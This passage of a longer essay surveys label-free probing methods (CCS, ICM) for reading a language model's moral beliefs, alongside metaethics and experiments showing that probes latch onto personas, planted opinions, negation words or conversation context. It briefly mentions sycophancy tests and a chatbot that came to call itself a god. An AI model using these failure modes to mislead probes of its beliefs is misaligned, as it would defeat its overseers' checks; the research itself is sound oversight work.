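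A stronger subtraction that removed every product of the answer word and a property of the question would also remove correctness, which the search is meant to find. Correctness is such a product because "Yes" is the correct answer when the act is wrong and "No" is correct when it is not.

A further condition is that the model must represent the product of the answer word and the topic along a separate direction. Otherwise a linear probe can't read the product, because no weighted sum of the two equals it. In Farquhar and colleagues' distractor experiments, linear probes picked up combinations of this kind even when the distractor was a random word at the end of the prompt, though it is unclear why a model would represent such a combination for an irrelevant topic.

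The combinations that matter in ethics are more useful for a model to compute. For example, the answer word multiplied by a compliance officer's verdict shows whether the officer would agree with the text, which helps predict what the officer writes next.

The subtraction may not fully remove the answer word either, as Huben (2022) pointed out in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*. Suppose one activation is 1 after "Yes" and −1 after "No", but with the sign reversed in 10% of texts. The "Yes" average is 0.8, so after the subtraction most "Yes" texts have a value of 0.2 and the exceptions have −1.8. The "No" texts have the same values with opposite signs. The sign therefore still matches the answer word 90% of the time. A probe that used it would label nearly every act wrong, and would look accurate on a list made up mostly of misdeeds. Burns replied that in practice the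 method seemed to work rather than find odd features like this, and Huben was satisfied.

### How many consistent features there are

If a model had only a few features that behaved like truth, a researcher could list them all and work out which one was the model's own view. Burns argued for this approach in 2022. In Huben's summary, Burns expected a very capable model to have about three such features: what a human would say, what a superhuman AI with good aims would say, and what one with bad aims would say.

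Huben expected hundreds of labellings to pass the test, because language models are good at role-play. A model might represent an anarcho-syndicalist version of a superhuman adviser, a bland liberal version, and many others whose views overlap in complicated ways. Most of them might be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues also expect many labellings to pass, since models represent the beliefs of many different people. They add that requiring further kinds of consistency might not help, because a simulated person's beliefs would tend to be consistent in those ways too.

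Writing about moral questions often consists of people with different outlooks arguing, and a model that predicts both sides has to keep track of both. This weakens one possible argument for the small number, which is that a model need not work out every persona's opinion of every sentence. The argument is stronger for a subject like arithmetic, because few texts make a compliance officer's view of it relevant.

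Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one candidate feature out of 1,024, if each answer eliminates half of those that remain. The number of candidates is therefore less of a problem than finding claims that divide them and have a known answer. Everyone would trust the answer about torture in the table, for example, but it eliminates none of the candidates.

Roger tested whether CCS picks out a unique feature by fitting a probe, then another whose direction had to be at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both, and so on for 20 rounds. The models were UnifiedQA and GPT-J, on datasets where a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds when each probe was fitted to all the datasets together, especially with UnifiedQA, where excluding the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. Combinations of these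 directions often worked as well. Since each of the 20 could be in or out of a combination, Roger estimated that singling out the right direction would take at least 20 bits of information, enough to choose among about a million possibilities.

A CCS researcher replied that all these probes might sort the statements in nearly the same way. For example, if every true statement had activations (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one had (−1, −1, …, −1), a probe that read any single activation would separate true from false perfectly. These probes would be at right angles to one another, but they would all detect the same feature.

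Roger also found that removing a single direction, the one between the average true statement and the average false statement, reduced both CCS and labelled probes to about 50% accuracy. The CCS researcher took this as a sign that there was functionally only one truth-like feature. This inference is also uncertain, because commenters pointed out that the same thing happens with made-up data unrelated to language models. Removing the direction gives the two clusters the same average, and a flat boundary can rarely separate such clusters.

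The reply is right that different directions need not mean different views. Two probes that are each 90% accurate must agree on at least 80% of the questions, so Roger's probes must have agreed far more often than the utilitarian and Kantian columns, which agree on one claim in six. But the experiment could not have found such rival views, because it used questions with agreed answers, on which truth and common opinion coincide. The hospital could run a better test by repeating the 20 rounds on disputed moral claims and comparing the probes' labels instead of their directions.

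Schouten and Bloem's ranking offers another way to count directions, because it scores each one by how strongly the two halves of the pairs oppose each other along it (its eigenvalue). On a set of Amazon product reviews, one direction clearly stood out. On COPA, two did, and sentiment ranked above truth. When they varied both the country and the word "not" in statements about cities, three directions together encoded whether the statement was true and whether it was negated. The scores were also spread more evenly on the datasets where CCS was unreliable.

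So the number of prominent consistent features depends on the list of questions. If the hospital ran this method and found several high scores, it would know that its pairs differed in more than one respect. A single high score would be less informative, because consensus, most moral theories and most personas give the same labels to a list of easy claims, and one direction could match them all.

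### The parallel with unsupervised disentanglement

Farquhar and colleagues compare their result with an earlier one about images. A picture of a disc on a blank background depends on a few underlying factors, such as the disc's horizontal and vertical position. Researchers had hoped that a neural network could recover such factors from the images alone and represent each with a separate number, which is called disentanglement. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that disentanglement is impossible without inductive biases in both the method and the data.

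Suppose the horizontal position x and the vertical position y are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. We could also describe each disc by its positions along the two diagonals, (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, which are independent and follow the same bell curve too. Moving the disc sideways changes one number in the first description but both in the second, so the second description mixes the factors of the first. Both descriptions predict the same collection of images, so no number of images would reveal which pair of factors had generated them. Locatello and colleagues proved that any set of two or more independent factors with a smooth enough distribution has infinitely many such alternatives.

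They then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven datasets. Random starting points and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They left open the possibility that the goal could be reached, since real data may have structure that a method with the right bias can use. But the method needs a bias to select one solution, and that solution will be right only if the bias suits the data.

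The same two requirements apply to a search for moral beliefs. A preference for salient directions can make CCS select one labelling of the six claims, but that labelling will be the model's own view only if that view is the salient one. Locatello and colleagues could check whether their methods' biases suited the data because each dataset included a record of the true factors. The hospital has no such record for the claims about meat, luxuries and lying to a murderer.

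## Why consistency settles less in ethics than in matters of fact

We can also search for a model's factual beliefs without labels, but in that case the model's training has partly made up for the missing labels. Suppose a faulty pump gives a patient ten times the intended dose of morphine and nobody notices. The next entry on the chart may still read "hard to rouse, breathing slow", because the drug acts on the patient whatever the staff believe. A model trained to predict hospital records therefore predicts better if it represents the dose the patient really received. Someone who assumes the normal dose can explain one slow breathing rate some other way, but they need another explanation for each further reading like it.

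This pressure towards the truth is uneven. A model also has to represent popular misconceptions, and some facts, such as what Cleopatra ate on a given morning, have hardly any effect on what people write. But most facts of practical interest do affect it, which gives some reason to expect truth to be among a model's prominent features.

### Whether moral facts leave a trace

The record of the nurse who gave the unapproved painkiller might include the patient's relief, a colleague's complaint and a disciplinary hearing. The drug explains the relief, and the colleague's belief that the nurse did wrong explains the complaint and the hearing. It is hard to find an entry that depends on whether the nurse really did wrong.

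Robust non-naturalist realists hold that moral facts are not the kind of fact that science studies. David Enoch, who defends the view in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), holds that such facts cause nothing. Russ Shafer-Landau, in *Moral Realism* (2003), ties moral facts more closely to the natural facts that make them up, but doubts that moral facts have any causal power of their own. If these realists are right, moral facts leave no trace in training text beyond people's beliefs about them.

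We can put this in terms of probability. Take two moral theories, A and B, and hold fixed the natural facts and everyone's moral beliefs. Then

odds of A against B after reading the text = odds before × P(text | A) / P(text | B)

If moral facts cause nothing, moral theories A and B give the text the same probability, so the ratio of those probabilities is 1. Someone who thought A twice as likely as B before reading the text should still think so after a trillion words of it. The text can favor one theory over the other only if people's moral beliefs are evidence of what is right.

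Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, describes a man who helps a stranger in need because he thinks he ought to. A full biological account of him would include his conclusion and the act that followed, but not the fact that his conclusion was right. Likewise, a full account of a language model could explain why the model classifies the nurse's act as wrong without settling whether the act was wrong.

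Realists usually add that natural facts fix the moral ones, so two acts alike in every natural respect cannot differ in wrongness. A model that represented the patient's pain, the protocol and the risks would then have all the facts the answer depends on. It would still need the principle that leads from those facts to a verdict, and grasping the principles people use helps a model predict text whether or not those principles are correct.

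Language models learn to add, although numbers don't cause anything either. We need arithmetic to explain why a shopkeeper runs out of change or a program crashes, so a model with false sums would predict such events badly. Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that moral facts lack even this explanatory role. A physicist explains a trail in a cloud chamber by the passage of a proton. But we can explain why an onlooker thinks it wrong to set fire to a cat by citing only the fire, the cat and the onlooker's moral outlook.

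Naturalist realists disagree, because they identify moral facts with natural ones that do have effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, David Copp, for example, thinks that moral truth depends on which standards it would be rational for a society to choose, given its needs, values and circumstances. A code that rewarded betrayal would make cooperation difficult, and historians would record the results. If Copp's theory is right, a model could learn a great deal about morality from such records. But a critic could accept the records and still deny that serving a society's needs makes a standard correct, so the records are not enough to settle which theory is right.

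### Enoch's explanation of the correlation

If moral facts don't affect our beliefs, it would seem to be a coincidence if many of our moral beliefs were true. Sharon Street pressed this objection in 2006, arguing that evolution shaped our values by their effects on survival and reproduction and not by their truth. Enoch replies that two things can correlate without either causing the other, and offers an explanation in three steps:

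1. Natural selection favoured creatures whose values helped them to survive.
2. Survival is, at least generally, good.
3. The values that selection favoured therefore tend to point towards what is good, and reasoning can improve on them.

If this works, the training text carries some information about moral truth, because the truth correlates with people's beliefs, their beliefs shape what they write, and the model learns from their writing.

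The second step is itself a moral claim, and Street objects that the argument assumes part of what it is meant to support. Enoch answers that any defence of a whole field of belief must rely on some beliefs within it, just as we cannot check our eyesight without using our senses. He concedes, however, that some luck remains in the fact that survival is good. Even if we grant the second step, the correlation is too loose to help much with disputed claims. It gives some support to the belief that agony is bad. But selection probably favoured concern for relatives and allies over concern for strangers and animals, so the correlation gives little reason to trust common opinion about factory-farmed meat or about buying luxuries while others starve.

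### Rival coherent systems

Philosophers had already faced a general form of this problem. According to a coherence theory of justification, a belief is justified by how it fits with other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives C. I. Lewis's 1946 definition, on which a set of claims is coherent if each becomes more probable given all the others. For example, a coherent set might contain the claims that John was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns the type of gun the robber used and that he deposited a large sum of money the next day.

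Mutual predictability, the main part of the ICM score, is close to Lewis's idea. One difference is that Lewis asks whether the other claims raise a claim's probability, whereas ICM gives a higher score to any label with a high probability, even if the model would have been just as confident without the other labels.

The alternative-systems objection is that for any coherent system of beliefs, there could be equally coherent systems that contradict it. If coherence were enough for justification, all of them would be justified, so coherence can't be a sign of truth. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) makes a similar point about moral theories. It defines coherence by three structural requirements, including consistency, and points out that a theory could meet all three without producing a single verdict that anyone finds attractive. Its clear example of a coherent theory is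 utilitarianism, whose single principle resolves every conflict within the theory.

Requiring more than consistency rules out some sets of beliefs. Laurence BonJour, who defended a coherence theory in 1985, also wanted many strong inferential links between beliefs, few isolated groups of beliefs and few unexplained anomalies. But a worked-out moral theory can do well by all these standards, and BonJour gave no rule for weighing them against each other when one system has more links and another has fewer anomalies.

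BonJour replied to the objection mainly by requiring that a system keep taking in "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which simply occur to us, as when we look at a desk and see a red book. A false system would sooner or later have to absorb observations that do not fit. Critics answered that observation then provides the justification that coherence was supposed to provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such theories may be better classed as weak foundationalism, the view that coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have some credibility but cannot justify beliefs from scratch.

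Lewis compared coherent beliefs to witnesses whose stories agree, and an invented example shows why the witnesses' initial credibility matters. Suppose there are 100 suspects, and each witness has a 20% chance of naming the culprit and otherwise names one of the 99 innocent people at random. Two independent witnesses both name the culprit with probability 0.2² = 0.04, and both name the same innocent person with probability 0.8²/99, or about 0.0065. If they name the same person, that person is therefore guilty with a probability of about 86%. The probability would be 1% if both witnesses guessed at random among all 100 suspects, and 20% if the second witness just repeated the first.

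It is unclear which of these cases applies to ethics. Moral intuitions are spontaneous enough. Gibbard begins with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that people mostly reach moral verdicts through quick emotional reactions and then argue for them like lawyers. But when we seem to see a red book, the book itself explains why, and robust realists cannot use moral facts to explain moral intuitions in the same way. Haidt's account also gives a reason to distrust agreement between people's principles and their verdicts, since they may have chosen the principles to suit the verdicts. A language model learns both from the same writers, so any agreement between them in its labels does not come from independent sources.

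A realist can instead treat basic moral truths as a priori, or knowable by thinking, without observation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* notes that BonJour himself did not think a priori beliefs needed coherence to be justified. On that view, reflection can show directly that torturing someone for fun is wrong. This would answer the objection, but only by relying on something other than coherence.

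### Moral disagreements that rest on factual errors

Observations do bear on moral views indirectly, because moral views usually depend on factual beliefs. *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster, 2017) gives the example of Laura, who does not know that bluefin tuna is endangered and sees no reason not to order it. Once she finds out, she concludes that she was mistaken by her own standards. If she already knew this and believed that nobody should order endangered species, but had not connected the two, checking her beliefs for consistency would be enough to expose the mistake.

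Both kinds of error probably underlie many moral disagreements. People who defended slavery often relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved, and someone who thinks fish feel no pain may change their view of fishing after reading the evidence. A model that is accurate about the facts could rate such outlooks as less coherent if the claims it labels include the factual ones they depend on.

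This reply has limits, however. Gibbard, following G. E. Moore, argues that two people could agree on every empirical fact and still disagree about, say, whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The one who is wrong need not be ignorant of any fact, confused about any concept or making any logical error. The utilitarian and strict Kantian labels for the six claims discussed earlier do not seem to rest on any factual mistake either.

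### The coherent Caligula

The standard test case, which Gibbard described in 1999, is an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants to torture people for fun. This Caligula knows all the relevant facts, has imagined the alternatives and has no other aim that would count against torture. Most people would say he is making a terrible mistake, but we can't show this by pointing to a contradiction in his views.

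Street, a Humean constructivist, thinks that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values together with the facts. Street therefore accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture, a conclusion many people find repellent. Street adds in a 2009 paper that we have trouble imagining such a figure properly, and that if we did, he would seem more like "an interesting visitor from another planet" than a human being. Hopster similarly argues that the historical Caligula was probably mistaken by his own standards, since there is no sign that he was well informed or reflective.

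Some realists reply that a coherent eccentric is not fully rational, because certain aims are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational, since the day of the week makes no difference to how much something hurts.

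The man may seem irrational partly because of how we fill in the story. Street observed that if his preferences change at midnight and he regrets the operation on the day, his earlier and later selves are working against each other. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) agrees that this complicates the case and argues for a different reading of Parfit's example. If the man stays coherent throughout on some reading, Parfit's verdict requires a standard of rationality beyond coherence. A search for moral beliefs would have to add that standard as an assumption.

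Kantians are more optimistic about coherence. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything is committed, on reflection, to valuing humanity. If she is right, Caligula is incoherent and consistency settles a good deal in ethics. But on her account the commitment comes from being an agent who acts for reasons, and neither CCS nor ICM tests for it.

Some philosophers close to Street's view also want to say that something is wrong with Caligula, and they look for the fault outside his reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Lenman holds that the failure is political rather than a defect of reflection, and Dale Dorsey holds that an immoralist is socially dysfunctional and self-defeating but not incoherent.

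### The starting points of reflective equilibrium

Rawls later developed his 1951 procedure into reflective equilibrium, the best-known attempt to make coherence useful in ethics. It starts from considered judgments, those we make in conditions suited to careful moral thought. When these conflict with the principles meant to explain them, we revise one or the other until they fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* also describes a "wide" version, in which we consider rival principles and the philosophical arguments for them as well.

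Richard Brandt objected in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that making our moral beliefs coherent might only rearrange our prejudices. He argued that greater coherence does not make beliefs better justified unless some of them are already credible for other reasons. Peter Singer had complained in 1974 that our starting judgments may be left over from discarded religions, distorted attitudes to sex or customs that once helped a group survive. A theory that fits such judgments closely may just reproduce their faults.

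In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgments include the claim that we are morally required to kill at random now and then. This person might follow the method of reflective equilibrium without mistakes and reach a stable set of principles that still includes the requirement. They conclude that the method leads to reasonable views only if it starts from reasonable judgments.

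Defenders say this underrates the method. *In defense of reflective equilibrium* (2013) argues that the charge of navel-gazing rests on misconceptions about how the method works. The wide version allows much outside criticism, including evidence about where our judgments come from, so a person could give up a judgment after learning that it came from a defunct taboo. Singer later accepted that a version wide enough to let us reject all our ordinary moral beliefs would escape the objection, but thought it would no longer be a distinctive method. Another defence is that nothing better is available. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* starts from the premise that we cannot derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, which leaves us little choice but to rely on human judgment of some kind.

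ICM resembles the narrow version more than the wide one. It changes labels to fit other labels, but it does not present the model with rival theories or trace where a verdict came from. It also skips the initial safeguard of selecting judgments made in good conditions.

The starting points would matter less if everyone who reasoned well reached the same conclusions. Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), expected nearly all of us to reach similar moral beliefs if we knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He tried to show that the best versions of Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist ethics already agree. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people, who have all the relevant information and a maximally coherent set of desires, would come to want the same things done in the same circumstances.

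Parfit held that moral truths don't depend on our agreeing about them, but he accepted that lasting disagreement in ideal conditions would be a strong reason to doubt that there are any we can know. Smith, by contrast, holds that claims about what we have reason to do presuppose that rational people would converge, so if they would not, there are no such reasons.

There is little evidence for either claim. Disagreement over slavery has narrowed greatly, which fits both claims, but moral philosophers who have read the same arguments still disagree about whether to lie to a murderer. Nobody has reasoned in the ideal conditions, so this disagreement does not refute Parfit or Smith. Agreement would also be hard to interpret. Hopster points out that people share most of their evolutionary history and many of their needs, so they share many values whether or not there are independent moral truths.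 Agreement between separately trained models is hard to interpret for a similar reason, because they are trained on much of the same text.

### What several coherent labellings would mean

Suppose the hospital runs its search and finds four coherent labellings of the disputed claims, none of which rests on a factual error. A robust realist would say that at most one of them is entirely true, but the hospital could not tell which ones were wrong. All four might contain mistakes, and even a claim on which they all agreed could be false.

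The realist can appeal to a common intuition that when two people disagree about morality, one of them must be mistaken. Hopster cites experiments in which this intuition varied with the moral issue. In a 2013 study, people treated the wrongness of robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as objective in 60 to 85% of cases. For abortion in the first three months, the figure was only 15%, even among those who regarded abortion as a moral issue. These results weaken the claim that ordinary thinking supports realism on every moral question. There could still be a fact about whether abortion is wrong, because people could be mistaken about which moral questions have objective answers.

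For a Humean constructivist, each of the four labellings could be correct relative to a different standpoint, meaning someone's full set of values. Coherence is then part of what makes a moral judgment correct, and the hospital's question becomes whose values should guide its advice. But a coherent labelling would qualify only if it followed from the values of an actual person or group, and perhaps nobody holds the outlook of a compliance officer that a model makes up.

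Hopster uses this approach to treat objectivity as a matter of degree, so that a moral claim is more objective the more varied the standpoints from which it follows. The claim that torture for fun is wrong would score very high, though perhaps not perfectly if a coherent Caligula is possible. The hospital could compare its four labellings in this way, but the result would depend on which standpoints it included, and ten personas with nearly the same values would add little more than one would.

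Other constructivists reject this relativity. T. M. Scanlon, for example, holds that an act is wrong if it would be prohibited by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On his view, a labelling could be coherent and still wrong for everyone, and finding this out would require arguing about which objections to a principle are reasonable.

According to Gibbard's expressivism, the four labellings are something like four plans. To think an act wrong is roughly to think that it warrants guilt in the person who did it and resentment in others, and judging when a feeling is warranted is much like planning when to feel it. If he is right, there is no further fact for a search of the model's activations to find. The staff can still argue about the nurse and decide that one labelling is right, but they are then deciding how to act and feel.

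It is less obvious on such a view why a labelling should be consistent at all. *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* raises this question about people who could do whatever seems best in each case, and presents two possible answers as unsatisfying. One is that they just prefer their values to be coherent. The other is that inconsistent preferences expose them to money pumps, series of trades that bring them back to where they started with less money. A hospital has a more ordinary reason to want consistent advice, since patients in the same situation should get the same treatment, but any of the four labellings would provide that.

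## Testing which feature a search has found

Suppose the hospital has run CCS on its list of claims and obtained a labelling with no contradictions. Before anyone debates whether the labels are right, the hospital can try to find out which feature they track. Several ways of checking this don't require a set of correct answers.

### Random probes and repeated runs

The easiest check compares the fitted probe with probes whose weights are random. Farquhar and colleagues followed Roger in using random probes as a floor. The comparison is fair only if the sign is chosen in the same way for both kinds of probe. A hundred coin tosses match a list of 100 binary labels 50 times on average, but if we may reverse all the tosses whenever fewer than half match, the average rises to about 54.

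Suppose the fitted probe agrees with a survey of the hospital's staff on 78% of the claims. If random probes average 55%, CCS has found a direction related to staff opinion. If they average 76%, most directions in the activations already sort the claims that way, and CCS has added little.

The hospital should also fit the probe many times from different random starting points. Burns and colleagues kept the run with the lowest loss out of ten, while Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 of theirs. Keeping one run hides any disagreement between runs, and because every labelling can have an equally low loss, the run with the lowest loss need not be the most accurate. If each run is equally likely to find either of two features, three runs will all agree by chance a quarter of the time, but ten runs will do so only about 0.2% of the time.

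It is best to compare the runs claim by claim, since two runs that match the survey equally often may label different acts as wrong. Agreement between runs shows only that the search is stable. For example, PCA returns nearly the same direction every time it is run on the same data, whether or not that direction is related to truth.

### Changing the prompt and the wording

A readout of what the model believes should not depend much on how the researcher introduces the question. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022. In one prompt, they asked only whether an answer was true or false. In another, they first said that a Professor Smith had been told to interpret each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. In a third, they gave the same instructions without mentioning the professor.

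Both longer prompts improved accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means, which sorts points into clusters. The effect was less systematic in the two other models. The researchers argue that a method that detected knowledge would not need an instruction to read questions literally. This is a little too strong, because the instruction can change what a question means. For example, someone who asks what happens when a black cat crosses your path may want to hear about the superstition. The researchers could tell which prompt worked better only because TruthfulQA has an answer key. If adding "answer as a careful philosopher would" changes a fifth of the hospital's labels, the hospital can't tell from the results which version to trust.

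Earlier parts of a conversation can matter even more. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used labelled yes-or-no questions about ethics to find an "ethics" direction in Gemma 3, a 2025 model. They then told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two questions with reversed answers. Unethical answers now scored higher along the direction than ethical ones. The researchers suspect that the direction tracked the answer the model was supposed to give in the conversation, which is normally the ethical one.

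For questions of fact, the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training set so that the new probe would not reverse under that prompt. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe's scores on basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but its scores on questions related to the conversation reversed. A science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. So a moral readout could pass a test on easy claims and still reverse on the nurse's case after a user has spent several messages defending the nurse. The hospital could check for this by comparing the readout's scores on the same claims before and after such a conversation.

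Rewording the claims exposes other failures. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used labelled plain statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", to train probes on the model LLaMA 30B. The probes classified new scientific statements with 81–83% accuracy, but negated ones with only 37–41%. A probe with 82% accuracy that ignored the word "not" would score 18% on the negations, so these probes accounted for it only partly. Adding negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53–60%.

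CCS did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann used plain sentences and their negations as contrast pairs. Its loss was between 0.003 and 0.013, far below the 0.2 that a probe would get by always outputting 0.4, but its accuracy was between 50 and 57%. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. It had mostly learned to detect "not", even though the researchers had subtracted each group's average activations, as Burns and colleagues did. The probes were small neural networks, which can detect differences that a linear probe would miss after the subtraction.

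Labelled probes can handle negation. *Truth is Universal* (2024), which cites this failure, reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. But the CCS result is a reason not to treat a low loss as a sign of success.

Sadiekh and colleagues ran a related control on harmful and safe statements. They replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", so that "not inferior" became "ttt inferior". In the larger models, this changed their two measures of coherence by about 0.27 and 0.32 on average, compared with 0.03 and 0.07 for switching between negated and rephrased pairs. The control alone can't show whether the word "not" or its meaning mattered, because the replacement removes both. But about 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones contained "not", so a probe that merely detected the word would be right only about 53% of the time. Probes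 on more than a quarter of the larger models' layers reached 75% accuracy on the main datasets.

### Adding a rival feature

A researcher can also add a feature to randomly chosen examples in the data and see whether the search finds it. This is especially useful in ethics because the researcher knows which examples have the feature, even if nobody knows the moral answers.

Farquhar and colleagues first tested a feature that is clearly not knowledge. They took prompts asking whether a film review was positive or negative and added "Banana" to the end of a random half and "Shed" to the end of the others. With Chinchilla, every label-free method classified the reviews no better than chance. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word, and a substantial number of the CCS runs matched it perfectly. Results on other datasets were less clear, and a version of another model, T5, fine-tuned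 to follow instructions, was less affected by the added words.

The next experiment used a prompt that described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copied. After each review, the prompt added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly at predicting the review's sentiment. Probes trained with labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the activations contained the right answer, but Alice's opinion was more salient. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and the ordinary T5, but it took several in the instruction-tuned T5. Modern chatbots may also be less affected by such opinions than pretrained models.

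Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the probes may have detected matching words rather than a representation of Alice's beliefs. The prompt ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", so a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the last word matched the one in Alice's opinion. A moral version of the test could avoid this by giving the opinion in different words. Instead of "a colleague thinks this is wrong", the prompt could say that a colleague would report the nurse.

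In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's outlook without giving her opinion on the case in question. The task was to choose the topic of a short text from two options. In the worked examples, Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company, when she answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on these texts but did relatively well on the other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic, and neither version of T5 showed the split.

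Matching words cannot explain this result, but the prompt makes it hard to call the probes mistaken. Each test text ended with "Alice says", followed by one of the two choices. The true continuation is what Alice would say, so a probe that followed Alice may have detected the truth about Alice rather than about the text. A prompt that ends "most doctors would say this is wrong" has the same ambiguity. The experiment still shows that a label-free search can return a character's verdicts, and that another run on the same data may not return them.

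The team also tried to recover political personas that the prompt did not describe. They collected propositions that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and looked for probes that tracked the views of people who held that stance. The probes they found were mostly inconsistent and had low accuracy. Most of the team remained 90 to 95% confident that CCS can find the beliefs of other entities, and one member was 75% confident. The failure matters to the hospital because it is worried about moral outlooks that come from the model's training, not from a sentence about Alice. Mahbub and colleagues used ICM to recover political groups' views, but their prompts named the groups.

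The hospital could run its own test by attaching a randomly chosen verdict from a colleague to each of 1,000 moral claims. A readout that ignored the colleague would match these verdicts about 50% of the time, give or take 3 points, so a 60% match would be clear evidence that the colleague's verdicts affected the readout. A match near 50% would rule out only that influence, and the readout could still be tracking some other feature besides moral truth.

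### Rivals that occur naturally

Canavan and colleagues used more realistic distractions in 2026. To test sycophancy, they added the sentence "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from one of two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy on mathematics problems by more than 10 points. Adding extra punctuation to a randomly chosen solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. The professor's opinion is probably more salient than the punctuation because it is more useful for a model to represent.

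A dataset can also contain rival features that nobody added. In a dataset of statements by public figures, political leaning was unrelated to accuracy. All the methods tracked leaning when the prompt asked about it. When the prompt asked about accuracy, most methods still tracked leaning, and the only exceptions were some that combined many probes. When the prompt asked whether a comment on a news site was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping matched the labels for toxicity about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better.

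Writing "morally wrong" in every prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the search will find a feature that represents moral wrongness. The test on political statements may exaggerate the problem, because a small model can recognise a left-wing statement more easily than it can recall whether a politician's figures were right. But moral claims probably have the same imbalance, since it is easier to tell which political side a claim about abortion comes from than whether it is true.

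### Lopsided training lists

Subtracting the averages should leave a probe nothing to detect if every claim on the list has the same answer. Canavan and colleagues tested this by fitting probes to sets of mathematics solutions that ranged from 0% to 100% correct, then measuring how well the probes ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones.

CCS and PCA did much worse when every training solution was correct than when the set was balanced, as expected. The researchers were surprised that both methods did at least as well as with a balanced set when every solution was incorrect. This may be because errors come in degrees. An absurd solution and a nearly correct one may differ along the same direction as incorrect and correct ones, whereas correct solutions are all equally correct. If so, a probe trained only on wrong acts could still find the right direction, because a murder is worse than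 a petty theft. But its threshold would be in the wrong place, so it could rank acts by how bad they are and still label the theft acceptable.

The methods did worse on a more realistic task, ranking safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen safe sequence scores higher than a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. When 99 or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no label-free method exceeded 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, which is unaffected by the mix of safe and malicious sequences, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Results were poor even on balanced data, partly because features such as answer length were salient.

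The hospital can test for this without knowing any answers. It can fit the probe to different subsets of its claims, such as serious harms, minor discourtesies and a mixture, and see whether the verdicts on a separate set of claims change.

### Mathematics mixed with political values

A method that cannot tell settled questions from contested ones is especially risky in ethics, because it may label the nurse's case as confidently as it labels torture. Canavan and colleagues tested for this problem with their mixture of mathematics solutions and political value claims. The political claims came from a collection of typically liberal and conservative statements. Another model rewrote these as answers to questions and kept only claims that nobody could objectively mark right or wrong. For example, one answer about the right to bear arms says that the law should treat it as fundamental to personal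 liberty.

Each method gave every item a truth score. To compare its confidence on the two subjects, Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the overall variation in the scores came from within the mathematics:

Relative confidence = ½V(M) / [½V(M) + ½V(P) + ¼(difference between the two averages)²]

V(M) is the variance of the mathematics scores, and V(P) is the variance of the political scores. The table applies the formula to three invented sets of scores.

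| Correct and incorrect mathematics | Liberal and conservative claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and −4 | 0 and 0 | 100% |
| 4 and −4 | 4 and −4 | 50% |
| −3 and −5 | 5 and 3 | 3% |

The top row shows the desired result, with firm scores for the mathematical claims and intermediate scores for the political ones. In the middle row, the scores for the political claims are just as firm as those for the mathematical ones. In the bottom row, the method has mainly learned to tell the two subjects apart.

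Every label-free method scored below 60%, though some ranked correct mathematics above incorrect mathematics more than 80% of the time. If the two averages are equal, a score below 60% means the political scores were at least 82% as spread out as the mathematics scores. In a shorter account of the same work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report that the methods were often at least as confident on the political questions as on the mathematics.

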